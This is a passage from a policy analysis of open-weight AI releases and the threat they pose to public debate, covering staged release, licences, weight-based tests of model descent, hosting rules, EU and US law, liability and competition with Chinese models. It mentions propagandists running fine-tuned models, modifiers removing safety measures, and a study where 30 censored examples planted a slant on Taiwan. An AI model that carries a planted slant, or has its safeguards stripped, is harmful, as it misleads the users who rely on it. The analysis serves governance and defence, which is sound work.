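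Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release in which the developer must show that wider release is safe before moving to it. One way they suggest to do this is a "safety case", a method used by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the developer makes a precise claim, supplies evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For public knowledge, the claim might be that publishing a model will not give propagandists a much more persuasive chatbot than they already have. The evidence would come from tests on versions that experts had fine-tuned to persuade, and the developer would have to explain why a propagandist could not do much better than those experts.

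The two proposals differ most over who sets the standard. Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on how much risk they tolerate. Özcan and colleagues regard such differences as the main problem, because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want government safety institutes to develop shared thresholds and tests, and eventually international standards, though they concede that new models appear much faster than formal standards.

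### A staged release designed around public knowledge

A plan aimed at deception and slanted answers would need rules for stopping that the developer published before the first stage. It could work like this:

1. For about three months, an outside team runs persuasion tests on fine-tuned copies of the model, which stay on the developer's servers, and on the best models that other developers have already published. It also tests for false accusations and slanted answers. The release stops if the new model can shift opinions by at least 3 points more than the others on a 100-point scale, or if it makes convincing false accusations much easier to produce.
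2. For the next three months, the public has hosted access. The developer looks for influence operations and records how far each one spreads and what it used the model for. The release stops if an operation reaches real users on several platforms by doing something that existing open models could not do.
3. About a hundred researchers and journalists then get deeper access through servers that the developer does not run. They look for censorship, bias and planted falsehoods in many languages, and test whether any watermark survives fine-tuning. The release stops if they find a serious slant that the developer cannot correct and that ordinary users would be unlikely to notice.
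4. Before the weights come out, the outside team repeats the first comparison. If the model passes, the developer publishes it with all the test results and a basic version trained only to predict text, which helps researchers trace later changes. Hosts and researchers then keep track of altered versions, and what they learn affects the rules for the next model.

The final round of tests is necessary because better ways to train a model for persuasion may appear during the earlier stages. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend new tests whenever the form of release changes.

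A test with thousands of volunteers could detect a 3-point difference, but there is no scientific reason to set the threshold at 3 rather than 2 or 5. The choice depends on how much extra deception a society will accept in return for the benefits of an open model, so the developer should not make it alone.

A developer that compares each stage only with its own last one can publish almost anything if it makes the steps small enough, so the comparison also has to be with other developers' models. Suppose OpenAI had decided to stop if a new version of GPT-2 scored at least half a point higher for credibility than the last published one. The step from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, so OpenAI would have stopped there. If it had first published a version halfway between the two, both steps would probably have passed.

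An independent panel should apply the rules, since it would be safer than the developer or a government. The developer loses customers while it waits, so it may not want to find a reason to wait longer. A government has the authority to stop a release, but might use it against a model that answers awkward questions about its leaders. The panel could include two scientists who study persuasion, an editor, someone from a government safety institute and someone who builds products on open models. It should rule only on the published tests and give its reasons publicly. Any hold should expire after six months unless the model fails again, so that the panel cannot block a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

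### How much the stages could catch

The plan's second stage is the easiest to avoid. An operator like CopyCop, which already runs its own models, has no reason to use a hosted service that might expose it when the weights will be available three months later. Some operators would still use the hosted service, as some do Claude and ChatGPT, but the most capable ones would probably wait for the weights.

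Finding no misuse at this stage would therefore reveal little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new model would be a great help to propagandists, and that three months of hosted access would expose this only 30% of the time. If nothing turns up, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

A developer that treated this as proof of safety would be wrong about one time in seven. The outside team has to provide most of the evidence, because it can imitate a capable propagandist instead of waiting for one to appear. It may still miss something that a military intelligence service, with more time and a larger budget, could find.

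In this example, the hosted stage has a 6% chance (0.2 × 0.3) of preventing a harmful release, so the wait is worthwhile only if that release would do at least 17 times as much net harm as the delay. This could be true of a model much more persuasive than anything available, because nobody could undo its release, but it is unlikely for another model that merely matches Kimi K3.1 Pro. For such a model, the developer could skip straight to checking for slant.

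Effects on public opinion appear too slowly to guide a staged release. GPT-2's release took nine months, which was long enough to survey people about individual articles but not to find out whether machine-written text was changing what Americans believed. Even after several years, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of one model from the effects of elections, wars and other models.

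The panel could look for earlier signs instead. Editors in a few towns could count letters from people they cannot trace, and researchers could test whether regular users of the model know more or less about local issues than similar people who do not use it. These measures would be rough. If the number of such letters doubled, nobody could be sure that the new model had written them, and a propagandist might save the most damaging campaign until the weights were published.

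If the panel later concludes that publishing was a mistake, it cannot reverse the decision. Hosts can remove copies, social networks can look for accounts that use the model, and schools and newspapers can warn people. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar closed models, which may indicate what people are doing with the open one. These steps might limit the damage, but what the panel learns would mainly help it decide on the next model.

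### Who is left out

Gladstein's dissident would be among the last people to benefit. She cannot safely use the hosted stage, and she cannot apply for deeper access without revealing who she is. A journalist investigating corruption in an authoritarian country has the same problem. Applying could also create a record of the subjects that interest the journalist, and a government might demand or steal that record.

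The developer's country also affects who gets access. A Uyghur researcher who wanted to study how a Chinese model describes detention camps would have to ask a Chinese company for permission, and the company might have to tell the authorities. American companies may refuse applicants from countries under sanctions, or have nobody who can read the applicants' documents. Developers in any country also have a reason to turn away people who are likely to embarrass them.

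Researchers in poor countries may be left out even if nobody objects to them. All four of GPT-2's partners were well-known American institutions. A lecturer at a small university in Malawi is less likely to know anyone at the developer, have a lawyer to read the agreement or be able to pay for hosted computing. But that lecturer may be the only applicant who can tell that the model gives false medical advice in Chichewa. Gating also delays adaptation to neglected languages and wider participation by developing regions, which Tse and colleagues count among the main benefits of open weights.

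Vetting is also slow and easy to get wrong. One reviewer spending half an hour on each of 10,000 applications would need nearly three years. A reviewer in a hurry will probably rely on signs of respectability, such as an institutional email address and a list of publications, and might reject a freelance reporter who has neither. The people behind the International Burke Institute, the supposed research institute that ChatGPT users in Russia promoted, could have supplied both.

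An independent organisation could do some of the vetting better than a developer. A press freedom group, for example, could confirm that an applicant is a real journalist and give the developer a code instead of a name. It could also run the servers, so the developer would not see who was using the model or what they asked. But the group would still hold a list of names, and a small organisation may find it harder than a large company to protect that list from an intelligence service. Some places in the third stage could be reserved for people without an institution, and a grant could cover their computing costs.

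How much someone loses from a delayed release depends on which models they can already use. An activist who can run one of the best existing open models loses little by waiting nine months for a slightly better one. She loses much more if the new model would be the first to work well in her language, or the first capable one to run on her laptop. Publishing a smaller version early would help her, but the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a small model may also be enough for a propagandist.

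## Licence terms, legal duties and liability

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can watch or stop what people do with it on their own computers, but the developer, the host and the modifier may each still be bound by licence terms, have legal duties or owe damages. These are unlikely to deter a Russian propagandist. A company with customers in Paris or an office in New York has more to lose, so most proposals aim at companies.

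### What licences forbid

Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models forbids people to create or promote disinformation, impersonate others without permission, pass off the model's output as human or generate fake reviews. Some other developers use Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which combine open weights with a list of banned uses. The licence for BLOOM, a model released by an international group of researchers in 2022, bans verifiably false information meant to harm others. It also bans impersonation and publishing the model's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

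The rules on disclosure are the easiest to apply. CopyCop mostly rewrites real news with a slant, and Meta might struggle to prove that any one article was disinformation. But the network attributes its articles to invented journalists, which plainly breaks the ban on passing off the model's output as human-written.

Many popular open models come with no list of prohibited uses. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, both standard software licences that do not limit what people use the software for. OpenAI added only a short policy, in which it tells users to obey the law.

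If someone breaks Llama's terms, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model. Meta could do this to CopyCop, which very probably runs a modified Llama, but the files would keep working and John Mark Dougan lives in Moscow. BLOOM's licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nobody can do that to a copy on a disconnected laptop. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence explicitly prohibited it, and conclude that such terms are often hard to enforce. No developer appears to have sued anyone for spreading disinformation with an open model.

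A lawsuit would also raise the unsettled question of who is bound by the licence. A contract binds only people who accept it. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes this point about companies that train models on a competitor's output, and it applies equally to someone who gets the weights from a friend. Copyright, if it applied, would bind everyone who copies the files. But American copyright protects only what humans create, and a training program sets a model's weights automatically, so a court might decide that copyright doesn't protect them.

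Licences do influence ordinary businesses. A company that sells a homework assistant has investors and customers who may ask whether it complies, and it can't easily move to a country such as Russia, where the licence would be hard to enforce. Such a company is also much less likely than CopyCop to want to deceive anyone.

### How restrictions disappear, and how to trace a model's descent

Even people who would respect a restriction may never see it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Much of this is probably carelessness, since a programmer who picks a standard licence for a new app may not check the terms of the model inside it.

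People who modify models also ignore licence terms openly. Since Llama 3.2, Meta's policy has forbidden people to remove a model's safety measures, but uncensored versions are easy to find. To enforce the rule against someone who hides where their model came from, Meta would first have to prove that it was built from Llama.

Hugging Face gives modifiers a field in which to name the model they started from, but they can leave it blank or lie. The weights provide better evidence. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have no particular resemblance from one internal unit to the next. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a modified model stays close to its parent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test, which in simplified form works like this:

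1. Match each internal unit of one model with the unit in the same position in the other, and measure how similar their weights are overall.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's units and measure again. If the models are unrelated, the original order should do no better than a random one.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often it produces at least as much similarity as the original order.

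If none of 999 shuffles does, the probability of such a result from unrelated models is at most

1 / (999 + 1) = 0.1%

The test shows that two models share an ancestor, but not who made the changes or what they used the result for. Working out which model came first requires release dates. The test also fails when someone has trained a model from scratch on another model's answers, because the two share no weights.

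An investigator who has only a propaganda site's articles cannot run this test. Evidence of descent is therefore more useful against someone who modifies a model and publishes it than against someone who keeps the model private and uses it to deceive people. It could also show buyers of a history app that the app runs on a model with a known slant, if the app's maker gave an auditor the weights.

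### What a host can remove

Most people get open models from Hugging Face, which makes it the easiest place to intervene after release. Its rules forbid harassment and illegal content, among other things, and its staff can restrict or remove what users upload.

GPT-4chan was easy to judge because its maker had trained it to write hate speech. An uncensored general-purpose model is harder to judge because a propagandist might want one, but so might a researcher studying persuasion or a translator of violent testimony. Hugging Face can read the modifier's description of the model but does not know how people use it on their own computers.

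The site is also too large for its staff to inspect everything. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of three million models, the review would take 500,000 hours, or almost 300 years of full-time work. But 1.5% of the repositories receive nearly all the downloads. Reviewing those 45,000 would take about 7,500 hours, a year's work for four or five people. Such a review might have caught the models that CopyCop probably used, because Recorded Future's analysts identified them partly by their popularity.

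Removing a model from a hosting site leaves existing copies in place, including those from GPT-4chan's 1,500 downloads, and anyone can upload a copy to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Removal mainly affects people who have not yet downloaded the model and would not search far for it. For a model with a hidden slant, a warning could do more good than removal. If Hugging Face had put a notice on R1's page linking to Perplexity's corrected version, some makers of history apps might have switched. For gated models, Hugging Face could also help developers write to everyone who had asked for access.

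European law requires little of hosts in this area. Under the Digital Services Act, a host must let people report illegal content and must explain its removals, but most propaganda is legal. The Act also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections, which comes close to a duty to protect public debate. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). It probably falls below the threshold, although the law also counts visitors without accounts. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether a court would treat a model's weights as an ordinary post.

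Making hosts responsible for harmful models would also give them more power over what people can find. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the model host Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models there, so as the site's owner it would decide how visible its competitors' models are.

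Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt competitors. Nvidia's promise of openness would matter more if the department made it a binding condition of the deal, because advocates of open release worry about this kind of dependence on one company.

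### European law

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, with a description of the model's design, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some licence restrictions disqualify a developer from the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of terms that exclude companies with very large numbers of users, and Llama's licence has such a term.

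The exemption also ends if a model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The legal definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on "society as a whole", and the Act's preamble mentions disinformation and harm to democratic processes. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code of practice for these models recognises that open ones are hard to monitor after release. It therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on the model.

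A small model trained to persuade will usually fall below the Act's computing threshold, so these duties won't apply unless the Commission specifically designates it. Paisley, in *Weaponizing openness*, doubts that the Commission has the staff to assess so many open models for dangers such as sophisticated disinformation. Paisley wrote before the code was final and wanted stricter scrutiny of Chinese models, but a shortage of assessors would be a problem for models from any country.

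The threshold for modifiers is even less suited to deception. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally takes on a developer's duties only by using more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six, so fine-tuning this model on ten million tokens of partisan news takes about

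6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The modifier would have to train on about five trillion tokens to count, roughly 500,000 times that amount. Naseh and colleagues, by contrast, needed only 30 censored responses among 1,000 ordinary examples to make a small model avoid the subject of Taiwan.

Other parts of the Act apply to systems built with a model, whatever the model's size. The Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, which might cover a chatbot built to talk a father out of vaccinating his daughter. It also treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties on testing and human oversight, though these have yet to take effect. They would apply to a political party that openly offered voters a persuasive chatbot. A covert campaign would be breaking the law, but the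 law could be enforced only if someone discovered the campaign.

A separate EU law, the Product Liability Directive, covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes the link too hard to prove. Anyone who substantially changes a product counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a paid product is liable for defects in that product.

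These rules would help someone injured by following false medical advice from a defective app, though an older case suggests that even this claim might be difficult. An Austrian newspaper told readers to treat pain by leaving a horseradish poultice on for hours instead of minutes. A reader hurt her skin and sued. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble similarly states that information is not a product. A court would have to decide whether to treat a chatbot's false answer as a fault in the software or as inaccurate information, like the newspaper's advice.

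### American law

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them. It proposed collecting and evaluating evidence, and acting if the risks grew. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of the NTIA report, explains that models were changing too fast to judge whether open weights did more harm than good overall. It gives election deepfakes as an example of misuse, but its closing list of unanswered questions covers weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and sexual images, and leaves out public debate.

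American states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they publish the weights. The largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, and neither law is aimed at deception campaigns.

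Congress has discussed a national law but not passed one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that three senators were negotiating in September. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the developer could challenge that in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

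Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. The Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, said that a committee could take up a bill only after the November elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three other Senate proposals in a similar position: Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. A kill switch could not disable weights that people had already downloaded.

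A draft House bill would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another House proposal would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Trump administration has an unpublished framework for reviewing models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) considers the framework a licensing system in practice and says it is unclear which models it covers.

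Of the main laws and drafts, only the European rules on systemic risk define harm broadly enough to include damage to public debate:

| Law or draft | Harm it covers | Does this include harm to public debate? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Yes, but mostly for very large models |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property, lost personal data files | No |
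| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Deaths, injuries or damage on a similar scale | No |
| US Senate draft, September 2026 | Catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats | Apparently not |

### Who could sue

The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls product liability the bigger legal question about open models and finds no precedent for holding a developer negligent if its published weights later enable a large cyberattack. A hospital or bank hit by such an attack could at least show what it had lost, but it is hard to say who should bring a claim for harm to public knowledge.

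Suppose one person uses a modified open model to send a council four hundred letters urging it to close a library, and the council closes it. Thousands of residents are slightly worse off, but none has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. They would also struggle to show that the council would have kept the library open without the letters. The letters may be legal, because people are allowed to write to their council and to use a model to do so. If the sender invented the names on the letters, the council might have a complaint against that person, who would be hard to find.

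Suing the model's developer is harder still, because courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If an equally good open model was already available to download, the developer can argue that the letters would have arrived anyway. This is a legal version of the marginal risk question, and the evidence on ordinary propaganda text mostly favours the developer. The developer would have a weaker defence if its model were the first that could hold convincing conversations with thousands of voters, and if its own tests had warned of this.

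Another obstacle to holding the developer liable is that someone else chose to misuse the model. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime that it made easy and could have foreseen, but a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. Someone who trains a model specifically to impersonate a local doctor is much more directly involved in the harm than the original developer, and should be easier to hold responsible if anyone can identify them.

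Liability works better when there is a particular victim. Someone falsely accused of a crime can sue for defamation, and a newspaper can sue the operator of a fake site that uses its name. Even these cases can fail against an AI developer. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about mistakes. With an open model, the company that runs the chatbot would be a more natural defendant than the developer, since that company chooses the warnings people see and can correct the answers.

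### The free-speech objection

In the United States, some lawyers argue that the constitution's First Amendment protects models and their output. An article in Lawfare, a legal magazine, proposes treating language models as "pure speech", but concedes that this is contestable. If courts accepted this, they would uphold a restriction only if the government had a compelling reason and no less restrictive option. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to consider the question, who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

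Supporters of this view rely partly on a dispute over encryption. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to another Lawfare article, a court ruled that both his paper and his source code were speech, because people write source code in a language that other people can read. The case for treating weights as speech is weaker, since no person writes them or can read an argument in them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still regard limits on open release as a form of prior restraint, in which a government stops something before publication, and American courts are particularly suspicious of such restraints.

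*AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), a law review article, takes the opposite position. It argues that a model's output does not express the views of its developer or user, because the model can produce almost any opinion, including ones that neither holds. It compares the developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's own. It still allows some protection for tools that help people speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that weights get weaker protection than speech because they are tools for human expression and for other things, such as designing proteins. It accepts that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

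A rule against models that persuade or spread falsehoods would face strong free-speech objections even if model weights are only tools, because it concerns words and their effect on readers. A rule against models that help to make a virus instead concerns what the model enables someone to do. American law protects many false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material. European courts accept more restrictions on speech, as long as the restrictions are proportionate.

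The objection has less force against rules that don't restrict content. A government could require a developer to test a model and publish the results without deciding which opinions people may hear. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, likewise told NTIA that policy on open models might need to be tailored to the First Amendment. American courts have required such protections for film censorship. The government had to decide quickly, the case had to go promptly before a judge, and the government had to prove its case. By that standard, a government that held back a model for six months while it looked for evidence would probably be too slow.

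### Strict liability, a duty of care, or duties to test and report

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm that its model caused, however careful it had been. This gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But activists, broadcasters and schools use open models for free, so the developer would be liable for the harm while earning little from most uses. A non-profit institute like Ai2 might stop publishing its fully open models, which are the most useful ones for checking where a slant came from. Moonshot, which has fewer assets that an American court could seize, might keep releasing its models.

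A duty of care would require only reasonable precautions. American judges sometimes describe this as comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would prevent. If L is the size of the harm, and the precaution lowers its probability from P₁ to P₂, then leaving it out is careless when

B < (P₁ − P₂) × L

Suppose that a persuasion test costs $500,000 and that a harmful campaign would do $50 million of damage. If acting on the test would cut the risk from 4% to 2%, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm, and the developer should run it. If propagandists already have similar models, acting on the test might cut the risk only to 3.9%, preventing $50,000 of expected harm, and skipping it would be reasonable. The formula therefore puts most of the burden on developers whose models can do something new. However, nobody can reliably put a price on some harms, such as a town's loss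 of trust in letters to the newspaper, which limits the formula's use.

A regulator could enforce a duty of care without waiting for a victim to sue, as the Senate negotiators intended for catastrophic risks. But extending their draft to cover harm to public debate would be risky. A government with the power to block releases would be deciding which models endanger its citizens' beliefs, and it might judge models that criticise it to be the most dangerous.

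Duties to test and report avoid several of these problems, because nobody has to find a victim, prove what caused a change in public opinion or value the damage. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) favours mandatory safety tests for models from every country. Mishcon de Reya considers capability thresholds easier to justify in law than rules based on openness. The firm also approves of Anthropic's proposal to exempt smaller developers. For risks from persuasion, this makes more sense than exempting smaller models, since a large company could publish a very persuasive model with only eight billion parameters.

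Such duties still need careful wording. In 2024 an American appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and handled disinformation, because it forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A safer rule would require developers to report measurements: how far the model moved people's opinions before and after fine-tuning, how many of its factual claims were wrong, and which questions it refused in each language. Readers could then judge whether a refusal amounted to censorship.

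Hosts and modifiers could have lighter duties of the same kind. Anyone who publishes a modified model could be required to name the original model and describe the changes, with penalties for lying. Hosts could display this information next to the original licence and the developer's test results, keep warnings visible, and publish a list of removals with reasons. A hobbyist should have to fill in no more than a short form. A company that sells a modified model to schools could reasonably be required to test it again.

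None of this would stop CopyCop from running a model in private, and governments would still have to prosecute, sanction or expose such operations. But developers abroad want people to find their models. If Hugging Face had to mark a model as untested until its developer published the results of persuasion tests, Moonshot would have a reason to run them even if no American or European court could make it pay damages.

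## Whether one developer's or country's restraint changes what is available

A rule that keeps one model private protects public debate only if propagandists can't download an equally useful one from another developer. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, and American and European rules barely constrain them. Many people conclude that restraint in one country achieves nothing, and they are probably right about cheaply produced propaganda articles. Restraint could matter more for capable agents, and it could make censorship worse.

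### The substitution argument

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not do with the best published alternative, and only until someone publishes an equal. As a rough formula, the harm prevented is

(H₁ − H₀) × T

where H₁ is the harm people would do each month with the new model, H₀ is the harm they can already do with the best published one, and T is the number of months before an equal appears.

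Suppose propagandists would do $1 million of damage a month with a new model and can do $900,000 with an existing one. If a rival publishes an equal after ten weeks, or about 2.3 months, withholding the new model prevents

($1,000,000 − $900,000) × 2.3 = $230,000

If no published model were any use to them, the same wait would prevent ten times as much.

If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it could have kept that level of ability from the public for ten weeks at most. Kimi K2.5 got 148.2 on the research group Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many benchmarks. DeepSeek's V3.2, already available to download, had 146.5, and Z.AI's GLM-5.1, published ten weeks after Kimi K2.5, got 149.9. The delay might have been only two weeks, because Z.AI's GLM-5 came out 15 days after Kimi K2.5 and scored 1.6 points lower, a difference well within the margin of error.

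In the formula, the wait is fixed, but a developer's decision can change it. *Two Loops* (2026), by USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. If Moonshot stopped publishing, its rivals would have less to learn from and might take longer to catch up.

American companies that keep their weights private may also be helping rivals to catch up. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, mainly through distillation. If so, closed developers could slow those rivals by preventing distillation, without any new rule on open weights. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Dean Ball,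 who did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks its importance is overstated.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The wait is usually longer when the withheld model is one of the best closed ones. By Epoch AI's general score, the best open models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

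Estimates of how far a model lags can depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI found a lag of about eight months on a set of tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. Developers cannot train a model for questions they have never seen, so eight months is probably the better estimate for unfamiliar work.

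None of these tests measured persuasion, slant or the ability to run a propaganda campaign, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. People limited to consumer hardware also wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of up to a year earlier. A propagandist who can rent a server may therefore wait a few months for an ability that Gladstein's dissident, working on a laptop, would get after a year.

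CNAS, an American defence think tank, argues that people should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are (CNAS, 2026). This is sensible advice for deception, because once an open model can write a convincing fake letter to a council, it matters little to the council whether a closed model could write a better one.

### Articles, agents, persuasion and slant

Open models are already good enough to mass-produce articles, and CopyCop very probably does so with a small one from 2024. Agents that build an audience over months are a better reason for restraint, because open models still seem to be worse than closed ones at long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's open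 model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one attempt out of ten. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Propaganda campaigns differ from cyberattacks, but both require an agent to keep pursuing a goal when something goes wrong. Moonshot has since published a stronger model, so the gap may be smaller now.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a Z.AI engineer's view that publishing the strongest weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. A campaign to sway a town needs far less computing power. AISI estimated that a long hacking attempt, using 100 million tokens, would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developer's advertised price, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. A thousand agents each doing that much work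 would cost about $1,200 instead of $85,000. Once an open model can run a campaign well, price is unlikely to stop anyone. A delay of five months could still matter if it lasted until after a town's November ballot.

With persuasion, the answer depends on how much a model's size counts. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute went with 1.6 points of extra persuasion. On that basis, the larger model's advantage would be

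1.6 × log₁₀(66 / 5.8) ≈ 1.7 points

That is about half the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size. Withholding a model just because it is large would therefore prevent little persuasion. Withholding one that a developer had trained to be unusually persuasive might prevent more, but the developer would also have to keep the method and the training conversations private, because others could use them to train an open model that is already available.

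Slant can make the formula's result negative. Suppose Amazon stopped publishing weights and a Kenyan broadcaster built its news assistant on Qwen instead. If Qwen repeats more official propaganda than Amazon's model would have, then H₀ is larger than H₁, and withholding the American model adds to the harm. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would cause this kind of shift, pushing the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. The shift has already begun for other reasons. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

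### What Washington has tried

A week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of secretly distilling American models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to them. Neither measure would remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

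The technology companies' July letter was part of an industry campaign against such restrictions. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban on Chinese models to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames the tariffs for higher prices at home while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere. MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but wants open models tested.

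The House committees' report shows how much American companies would have to replace if they stopped using Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and its assistant, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. The committees' chairs, both Republicans, want the United States to build competitive open models, find out which Chinese ones its companies use, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) compares the models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later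 had to remove at public expense.

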